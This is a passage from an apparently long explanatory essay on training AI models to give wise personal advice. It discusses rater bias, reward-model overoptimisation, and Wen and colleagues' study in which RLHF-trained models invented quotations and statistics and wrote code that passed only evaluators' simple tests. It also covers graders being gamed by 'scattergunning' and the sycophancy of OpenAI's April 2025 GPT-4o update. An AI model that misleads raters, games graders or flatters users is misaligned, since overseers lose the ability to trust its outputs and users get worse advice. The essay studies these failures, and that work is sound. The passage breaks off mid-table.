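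*A moral Turing test* describes a similar bias. Participants often couldn't tell a model's moral justifications from a person's, but they agreed more with the ones they believed a person had written, regardless of the actual source. Developers can remove this bias by hiding the source from raters, but they can't hide the style because it's part of the text.

### Passing for Daniel Dennett

Nobody knows for certain which advice in these studies was better. In an earlier experiment, readers had to identify which of several paragraphs a particular philosopher had written, a question with a known answer. Leong's imitation proposal is attractive because it allows the same check.

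Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who is best known for his work on consciousness and free will. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model. For each question, they mixed Dennett's answer with four of the model's, which they had not selected for quality. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's.

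| Readers | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% |
| Guessing at random | | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80%. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer with certainty on 39% of the questions, and guessed on the rest, would do as well as the experts did. Even this may overstate how well they knew his ideas. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, apparently because some of them noticed that only the real Dennett called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry".

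Only five of the 25 experts chose Dennett's own reply to the question of whether a robot could have beliefs. Eleven chose an answer from the model, that some existing robots arguably have beliefs already. Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to it.

Supervised fine-tuning on one person's writings can reproduce his voice and many of his positions well enough that specialists mistake a paragraph of the model's output for his own. This worked with a model that is now very old, which is encouraging for Leong's proposal. But it doesn't show that the model reliably gives Dennett's views. One answer about animal suffering said that you can't treat a dog badly and, in the next sentence, that you can. Experts gave that answer 1.20 out of 5 for resembling what Dennett might say.

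They gave the same low score to an answer that called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. Ordinary participants, who rated how much each answer sounded like a real philosopher, gave it 3.59, compared with an average of 3.11 for Dennett's own answers. The two groups were answering different questions, and some philosopher might well say such a thing. But a developer who relied on ordinary readers would not have known that the model had misrepresented Dennett's views.

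Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that this wasn't a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine at length. They assume that experts who could ask follow-up questions would have told the machine and the human apart. A model has few chances to contradict itself in a single paragraph or a single reply to a reader's letter. Willa would learn more about an adviser by writing back with new information, such as that her son has just bought a car.

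### Grading a choice instead of a text

One way to keep eloquence out of the score is not to let the model write anything. In a situational judgement test, someone reads about an awkward situation and picks the best and worst of several responses. Employers use such tests in recruitment, and Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Professionalism*, describe one that helps to shortlist British doctors for specialist training. An invented item about Willa might offer these options:

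- Ask her son why he stopped paying.
- Tell her daughter to let the debt go.
- Repay the daughter herself and say nothing to either of them about it.
- Refuse to see either of them until they have settled it.

Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots a test of this kind in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the test had 12 scenarios with four options each, and that ratings from 109 human experts determined the right answers. Each chatbot took the test ten times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 276 applicants for pilot training, a well-educated and motivated group.

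All five chatbots did at least as well as the applicants. Claude, Microsoft Copilot and the assistant from you.com did better, and Claude scored highest. When a chatbot missed the best option, it usually chose the second best, as people do. Google's Gemini was less consistent, and sometimes rated the same action best in one run and worst in another.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found a wider gap on five emotional intelligence tests. Six models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original studies.

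Writing style is unlikely to explain these results, because the model only chooses one of four sentences written by somebody else. The tests are therefore better evidence than the ratings are that models recognise sensible behaviour in ordinary social life.

These tests still measure agreement, this time with a panel of experts. Mittelstädt told Dolan that answers to such tests depend heavily on culture, and that the chatbots' scores show how closely they match judgements common in the West. He chose the test because people's scores on it predict how they behave in real life, but nobody had shown that chatbots' scores predict their behaviour. The format also does part of the task for the model, as Snoswell and colleagues found that most tests of moral competence do. The first option on Willa's list is to ask why the son stopped paying, so a model only has to recognise a good question, which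 is easier than thinking of one.

### Recognising an adviser wiser than oneself

Someone had to choose the 109 experts, and someone at a newspaper had to choose Appiah, but it is hard to identify a moral expert. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. People who need moral advice on a hard case usually can't tell whether an answer is right, so they can't use the answers to find out who is an expert. A true expert could tell, but wouldn't need to ask. Plumbing is different because customers can see whether the leak has stopped, even if they know nothing about pipes.

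In *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the comparisons with Appiah. He says a reader who skims a letter and two replies might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. He thinks it wrong-headed to treat the average verdict of such readers as more reliable than Appiah's own. This seems right about the readers, but it takes Appiah's expertise for granted. Appiah's reputation also rests on other people's opinion of his judgement, although many of those people are philosophers who have read him carefully.

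According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the result partly to the AI's persuasiveness and partly to its having found a "cultural average". To illustrate the second explanation, suppose five readers of Willa's letter rate how hard her daughter should press for the money, from 0 to 10, and their answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. An adviser who recommends 5 is on average 1.6 points from a reader's view, while one who recommends 7 is 2.4 points away. If people prefer advice they already agree with, they will rate the first adviser higher even if 7 is right, and Appiah may sometimes be in the second adviser's position.

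Asking experts instead of the public doesn't remove the difficulty, since professional standing is also a matter of reputation. The Wharton panel's near-even split is also hard to interpret. It could have arisen because the eleven experts couldn't tell good advice from bad, because they saw clearly that the two replies were equally good, or because half firmly preferred each adviser. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how much the experts agreed with each other on each dilemma, which is what the reliability figures for trained raters measure.

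Despite the credentials problem, people often recognise advice that is better than their own. Willa may never have thought to ask whether her son can't pay or won't, but she can see at once that the question matters when she reads answer A. She can judge this because she knows the facts about her own family. Direct training depends on this ability, since raters who could approve only of what they would have written themselves couldn't teach a model to give better advice than their own.

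Readers judge advice best when it draws their attention to something they can check, and much worse when its value depends on experience they don't have. Suppose an adviser tells Willa that siblings who settle a debt through a parent usually fall out again within a few years. If that's true, it should change what she does, but she can't confirm it by thinking it over.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, holds that moral experts need to know moral theory, partly because they couldn't otherwise give non-experts expert counsel. An expert with a theory can explain a verdict, and a reader can then examine the explanation. *Justification optional* reports an experiment with 1,269 people which suggests that readers often don't. They accepted advice on a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with reasons than when it came without, and it made no difference whether the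 adviser was supposedly a chatbot or a person. Raters whose job is to compare two pieces of advice may read more carefully than people deciding whether to accept one, but developers can't assume that raters have weighed the reasons they were shown.

To test raters directly, an experimenter could take a reply to Willa, add an error that any close reader of her letter would notice, keep the tone the same, and count how many raters mark the reply down. This would measure only how well raters catch errors the experimenter can already recognise, but the comparisons with Appiah don't measure even that.

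### What newer models notice and what they leave out

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. Zhu and Lazar's comparison of models with philosophers is more recent, and it depends less on charm than a reader's preference does. Claude Opus 4.6 covered more of the philosophers' points in a checklist than in a free-form analysis, and the gap was wider for small models. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points in checklists and 54.4% in free-form analyses. A model's ordinary answer can therefore leave out a lot that it would include if asked for a list. Nobody asked philosophers to write free-form analyses under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether they would have scored higher or lower than the models.

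The models' habit of adding points of their own held up even on 100 dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar chose because the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. Across 11 models, points that only the models made outnumbered points that only the philosophers made by 5,748 to 2,542. The two sides tended to add different kinds of point:

| Kind of point | Only in philosophers' lists | Only in models' lists |
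|---|---|---|
| Connecting the reasoning to the conclusion | 102 | 816 |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Balanced framing of the dilemma | 103 | 597 |
| Effects on careers, money or reputation | 152 | 85 |
| Effects on institutions or the public | 198 | 135 |
| Effects on relationships or trust | 75 | 57 |

The models' extra points were mostly about how to think and would apply to almost any dilemma. The philosophers more often added points about what would happen to the people in the specific dilemma. A model classified the points, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the difference between the models and the philosophers is large.

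The Wharton researchers had similarly found that on four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about moving unattended gear on a beach, people were less willing to choose GPT-4 after reading its advice. Appiah had told those readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's replies were more abstract.

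## What happens when a model is optimised against raters who cannot check its answers

The readers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah judged finished replies. In RLHF, raters' judgements also change what the model writes next. If readers slightly overrate textbook prose, a survey of them will be slightly biased, but thousands of training steps based on similarly biased ratings can make textbook prose the model's main style.

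Leong had this problem in mind when he cited Goodhart's law against direct training. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. To take a family example, Willa might judge how well her children are getting on by whether both of them come to Sunday dinner. If she starts insisting that they come, they may sit through the meal in silence, and she will learn very little from their attendance.

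Two research teams studied how far a model can be optimised against a proxy before this happens, using tasks for which they had an answer key.

### A reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. They optimised a language model against one of the small models and used the gold model to check whether the answers were actually improving.

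They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ leaves the language model unchanged, but a larger $n$ still means stronger optimisation.

To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised distribution of answers had moved from the original one, using the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

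$$d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before optimisation and $\pi$ is the result. For best-of-$n$ the divergence has a simple formula, $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The average gold score $R$, set to 0 at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d)$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ depend on the size of the small reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. Roughly, $a$ and $a'$ describe how quickly the answers improve at first, and $b$ and $b'$ how quickly the improvement wears off. The second curve is unreliable near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

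### Finding the peak

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, which are invented values. The slope of the best-of-$n$ curve is $a-2bd$, so the true score peaks at

$$d=\frac{a}{2b}=2.5,\qquad R=\frac{a^2}{4b}=1.25$$

A distance of 2.5 is a divergence of 6.25, which best-of-$n$ reaches at about 1,400 answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt | Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
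| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers. In the experiments, the small reward model's own score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress from each row of the table to the next.

For reinforcement learning, take $a'=0.7$ and $b'=0.25$. The slope is $a'-b'\log d-b'$, which is zero at

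$$d=e^{a'/b'-1}=e^{1.8}\approx 6.05,\qquad R=b'd\approx 1.51$$

The divergence there is about 36.6, nearly six times the divergence at the best-of-$n$ peak. I chose these numbers to match a pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement but peaked at a higher true score.

Both peaks depend on constants that the researchers could estimate only because they had the gold scores. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model to prevent overoptimisation, but it didn't help much. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping the training early and gave no better true score at a given distance from the reference model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small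 reward models hardly beat chance.

### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues explain the curves with a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest kind is *regressional*. If the proxy is the true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected true quality of

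$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. Answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average, so random disagreement among Willa's raters would waste some of the training without making the advice worse.

A falling score needs another explanation, and the researchers mainly attribute it to the *extremal* kind. A reward model learns to associate a feature with quality in its training data, and optimisation then pushes that feature far beyond anything in the data. Their example is length, but for Willa the feature might be caveats. If the better letters in the training data contain one or two caveats and the worse ones contain none, a reward model may score a letter with nine higher still.

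In the *causal* kind, a feature accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Thoughtful counsellors may write long letters, but padding a letter doesn't make it thoughtful. In the *adversarial* kind, the model manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and cautioned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

One riddle from the experiment, about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how messy individual cases are.

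| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado is an example of ordinary overoptimisation. The pothole is more worrying, because the gold model also scored it above the sponge. The gold model learned from people's comparisons and also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, including cases where raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

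Developers can reduce extremal errors by collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b'd\log k$ to the true score. In the example above, two rounds would raise the score from 1.51 to about 2.56. This works because raters see the letter with nine caveats and can mark it down. If they like the caveats, the new reward model will repeat the error.

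### What more data can buy

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on comparisons in one step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

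Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on how much any method can gain from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In the simplified model, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, $K$ is how far the developer lets the model diverge from its starting point, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If $\sigma=1$, $p=0.01$ and $K$ is large, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26, and a million allow 4.45, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%. The general form of the law fitted the experiments closely, and it implies that developers should let the divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm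 of the amount of data.

Even this is an optimistic case for wisdom. Aouad and colleagues allow raters to make random mistakes, but they assume that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the true quality of the two. Raters who share a taste for eloquence don't fit that assumption, and collecting more comparisons from them won't remove their shared error.

### People with three minutes or ten

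*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had people judge a model's answers on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

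The researchers knew which answers were correct. For the reading task, they had the judgements of people who had no time limit, and for the programming task, they had about 34 tests per problem. They trained the reading model against two reward models, one specific to the task and one built from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests themselves.

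| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They still made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

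Suppose half of all answers are right and evaluators accept 80% of the right ones. If they also accept 46.7% of the wrong ones, an approved answer is right 63% of the time. If they accept 70.2% of the wrong ones instead, that falls to 53%, so approval is almost worthless as evidence that an answer is right.

After training, the reading model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing. It also argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas before training it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The programs written after training were harder to read, so students relied on tests, and faulty programs often passed every test a student wrote. In one example, a program that passed 26.8% of the full test set passed all of a student's tests, while a program from before training that passed 58.3% failed the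 first test a student tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself. This raised accuracy and made the models mislead evaluators much less. On the reading task, the models' arguments became so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "unsure".

Leong had suggested looking for signs of sycophancy in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own models, and it did little better than guessing. The same detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

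### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems with it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

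When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, the result reversed, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This undermines the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, without human evaluators. The code for the programming setting had milder faults: it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, as happened in released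 products trained on users' feedback.

The original researchers reply, in the same post, that cutting off long texts is common. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long articles. It is reasonable to study that limitation, but the paper should have said that the story was withheld on purpose.

We can learn more about training for wisdom from the dispute than from either result alone. The model became more truthful when the reward model could see the story, but when it couldn't, the model became more persuasive in one version and learned almost nothing in the other. Willa's raters are more like the reward model that couldn't see the story, because they have her letter but not thirty years of family history, her son's bank statements or her daughter's side. Wen's evaluators could have read the whole passage if they'd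 had more time, but more time won't give Willa's raters these facts.

### Without an answer key

Without the true scores, either experiment would have looked like a success. Gao and colleagues would have seen the reward keep rising, and Wen and colleagues would have seen approval of the programs rise by 14 points. Wen and colleagues point out that developers could be fooled too, because they check a model by reading some of its answers and can make the same mistakes as other human raters.

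A developer training a model to be wise has no answer key, but could build a partial one. In Wen's reading task, the key was the judgement of people with unlimited time. Suppose the developer recruits 200 willing families. Ordinary raters spend three minutes reading each family's letter and the model's reply. Experienced counsellors interview everyone involved, discuss the case for a week, and then judge the same reply. If training raises the quick raters' approval by ten points and the counsellors' by one, most of the apparent progress probably comes from the model becoming more persuasive.

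The counsellors' review would catch errors that more time and information can correct, but not a prejudice the counsellors share with the raters. The counsellors might also disagree with each other. Waiting to see what happens to the families would add evidence, though that has its own difficulties. If the developer then trained the model on the counsellors' verdicts, those verdicts would become the proxy, and the developer would need a new check.

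### Critics that help the raters

Developers can help raters instead of replacing them. Wen and colleagues mention several ways language models could do this, such as writing critiques and debating each other, but note that few researchers had tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. They cite mixed evidence on debate. One team found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions, but a later team found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

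Suppose a model tells Willa, "Your son can afford 300 dollars a month, so ask him for that." A critic model adds a note for the rater: "The letter doesn't say what he can afford." The rater rereads the letter and sees that the critic is right. On Wen's reading task, a critic could have exposed an invented quotation in the same way.

But the critic might also write that a fixed monthly demand will humiliate the son and end the relationship, which the rater can't check. If she trusts this claim because it is well put, the critic has the same influence over her as the original answer had. A developer who rewards critics for changing raters' minds would therefore be training for persuasiveness again. Rewarding them only for points that raters can verify would produce narrower criticism, but it would still be useful because much bad advice does fail on such points.

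### Models as raters

A model can also do the rating. It costs little to run and can read a 5,000-token story in seconds, which removes the time limit that hampered Wen's evaluators. But it may miss the same problems as the model it rates. Gao and colleagues similarly worried that errors in the different reward models in their own design may be correlated.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average against the standard the group expects of people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met that standard.

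These tests measured only how well models do the work, so they don't show how well models judge it. A model might recognise a better letter than it could write, as people often can. But if a model used as a rater can't do this, training will reward whatever it mistakes for good advice. If the rater preferred a model's letter to a counsellor's, a developer would find it hard to tell whether the rater was biased or the model's letter was better.

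The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, already shows these effects. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one critic's impression, and he doesn't show that AI graders caused the behaviour.

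### Written rubrics

A rubric gives a rater more definite criteria to check. For Willa's letter, a counsellor might write five: the reply asks why the son stopped paying, treats the daughter's claim as fair, considers instalments, protects the relationship, and leaves the decision to the family.

A model can satisfy all five with a reply that says a little about everything. The reply could include a question about the son's reasons, suggestions of instalments, forgiveness, a family meeting and a firm deadline, and a reminder that only the family can decide. Willa still wouldn't know what to do on Monday. Mercor (2026), a company that runs a benchmark of professional tasks, had to change its AI judge to handle what it calls "scattergunning", which seems to mean something similar. The new judge gives zero for a scattergunned item.

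That repair works when an item has one right answer, because offering several is then clearly a way to avoid choosing. But advice sometimes should include alternatives, such as one plan if the son can't pay and another if he won't. A counsellor could add a criterion requiring the reply to match each plan to its situation. Each added criterion makes the rubric harder to cheat, but people can add one only after they notice the cheat it is meant to prevent.

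### Splitting the judgement into parts

Raters who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check its parts. One rater could check whether the letter gives the son's reasons. A lawyer could check whether an unwritten loan is binding, and anyone with a calculator could check the instalments. A fourth person could check whether the draft message to the son contains a threat.

This would have helped a lot on Wen's reading task, where one person could have looked up each quotation. It also helps with Willa's letter, because an answer with a false claim about the law or an invented fact about her son is bad whatever else it gets right.

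Even if answers A and B both pass every check, someone still has to decide how much the daughter's fair claim matters compared with peace between the two. Splitting that question produces smaller questions of the same kind. Someone also has to choose which smaller questions to ask. If nobody thinks to ask whether the son has a gambling problem, nobody will check whether the advice allows for one. Snoswell and colleagues made the same complaint about tests that pick out the relevant facts in advance.

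### From easy cases to hard ones

Another approach is to train only on cases that raters can judge reliably, and hope that the model generalises correctly to the rest. People seem to learn partly this way, as McDowell's pupil does.

A small example shows what could go wrong. Let $F$ be the strength of the daughter's claim and $H$ the harm that pressing it would do, both from 0 to 10. A model gives fairness a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and advises her to press for the money if $wF>(1-w)H$. (Putting both values on one scale is a simplification.)

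| Letter | $F$ | $H$ | Advice if $w=0.3$ | Advice if $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The son is rich and laughs about the debt | 9 | 1 | Press | Press |
| The debt is 20 dollars and the son is ill | 1 | 9 | Let it go | Let it go |
| Willa's letter | 5 | 4 | Let it go | Press |

Any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 gets both easy letters right, so training on them, or on thousands more like them, can't distinguish the two models. The two models disagree about Willa's letter because it is the only one where the weight matters.

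Other parts of good judgement might transfer better from easy cases to hard ones. Noticing that a letter leaves out an important fact is much the same skill in both, and raters can check it in both. A developer could reasonably expect a model trained on easy letters to ask Willa why her son stopped paying, even if it had learned nothing about how to weigh the reason.

Wen's programming task is a reason for caution about the method, though not a direct test of it. The reward came from the two easiest checks on each problem, and the model learned to pass simple checks without getting better at writing correct programs. The researchers found this by running the other checks. For Willa's letter, the developer would need people who can judge the hard cases, at least often enough to find out whether what the model learned from easier cases carried over.

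## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on what users liked

Hired raters may be unable to check the advice a model gives Willa, but they have no stake in it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model trained partly on the reactions of ChatGPT users, who did have a stake in the advice they received. Thumbs-up clicks from users like Willa became part of the reward.

Willa knows her family better than any hired rater does, but she also has a side in the quarrel, and she usually rates the advice before trying it.

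### What changed in training

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's most widely used model, on Friday 25 April. It began withdrawing the update the following Monday and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

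The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. After supervised fine-tuning, the company applies reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, including rewards for being correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

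For example, suppose the primary reward gives 0.8 to a reply that asks why Willa's son hasn't paid, and 0.5 to one that praises her patience and takes her side. The thumbs reward gives the first reply 0.5 and the second 0.9.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Answer A | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher when the weight on the primary reward is below 4/7, or about 0.57. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights or the result of training without the thumbs reward, so it's unclear how much of the damage the thumbs reward caused.

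According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. If Willa had written to it while furious with her daughter, she might well have come away angrier.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company compared their clicks, preferences and usage. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some of them said it "felt" slightly off.

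The testers correctly sensed a problem with the model but couldn't say exactly what it was. Some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks to see whether the training had worked. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on a score. OpenAI would have done well to follow Aristotle's advice to listen to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say.

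Still, this is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt that way about half of all launches, a rule of stopping every launch that worried them would block many good models. A more modest rule would be to delay the launch until someone has found out what is bothering them.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results look good. It also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT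 for it much more than they had a year earlier.

### How agreement gets into preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had described the cause a year and a half earlier. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users questioned correct answers, the assistants often abandoned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

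To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points.

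A small preference can still have a large effect after training. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, a model optimised on their votes with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.1$ in the earlier formula) will give that answer about 92% of the time.

Some forms of sycophancy increased as Anthropic optimised Claude 2 against its reward model, but others decreased in a separate best-of-$n$ experiment. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the original training text or the demonstrations probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that training did not remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly discouraged it.

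They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though the misconceptions weren't their own. Part of the problem would therefore remain even if nobody enjoyed flattery, because people can't always recognise the truth.

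### Worse advice with better ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the kind of question Willa asks. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. People endorsed the user 39% of the time. The article gives the models' rate as 48% higher in one place and 49% higher in another. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post, argues that these figures must be percentage points, since the most agreeable model reached 94%. On that reading, the models averaged about 87%.

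The 87% figure counts only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved, and a typical model gave just 885 of these. It would probably leave out a reply that asked Willa why her son had stopped paying, so it doesn't measure how often models gave a verdict.

The second test is easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one of these posts, whose writer had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

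Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments comparing people who got a reply endorsing their behaviour with people who got one disapproving of it. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds.

| Effect of the endorsing reply | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict |
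|---|---|---|---|
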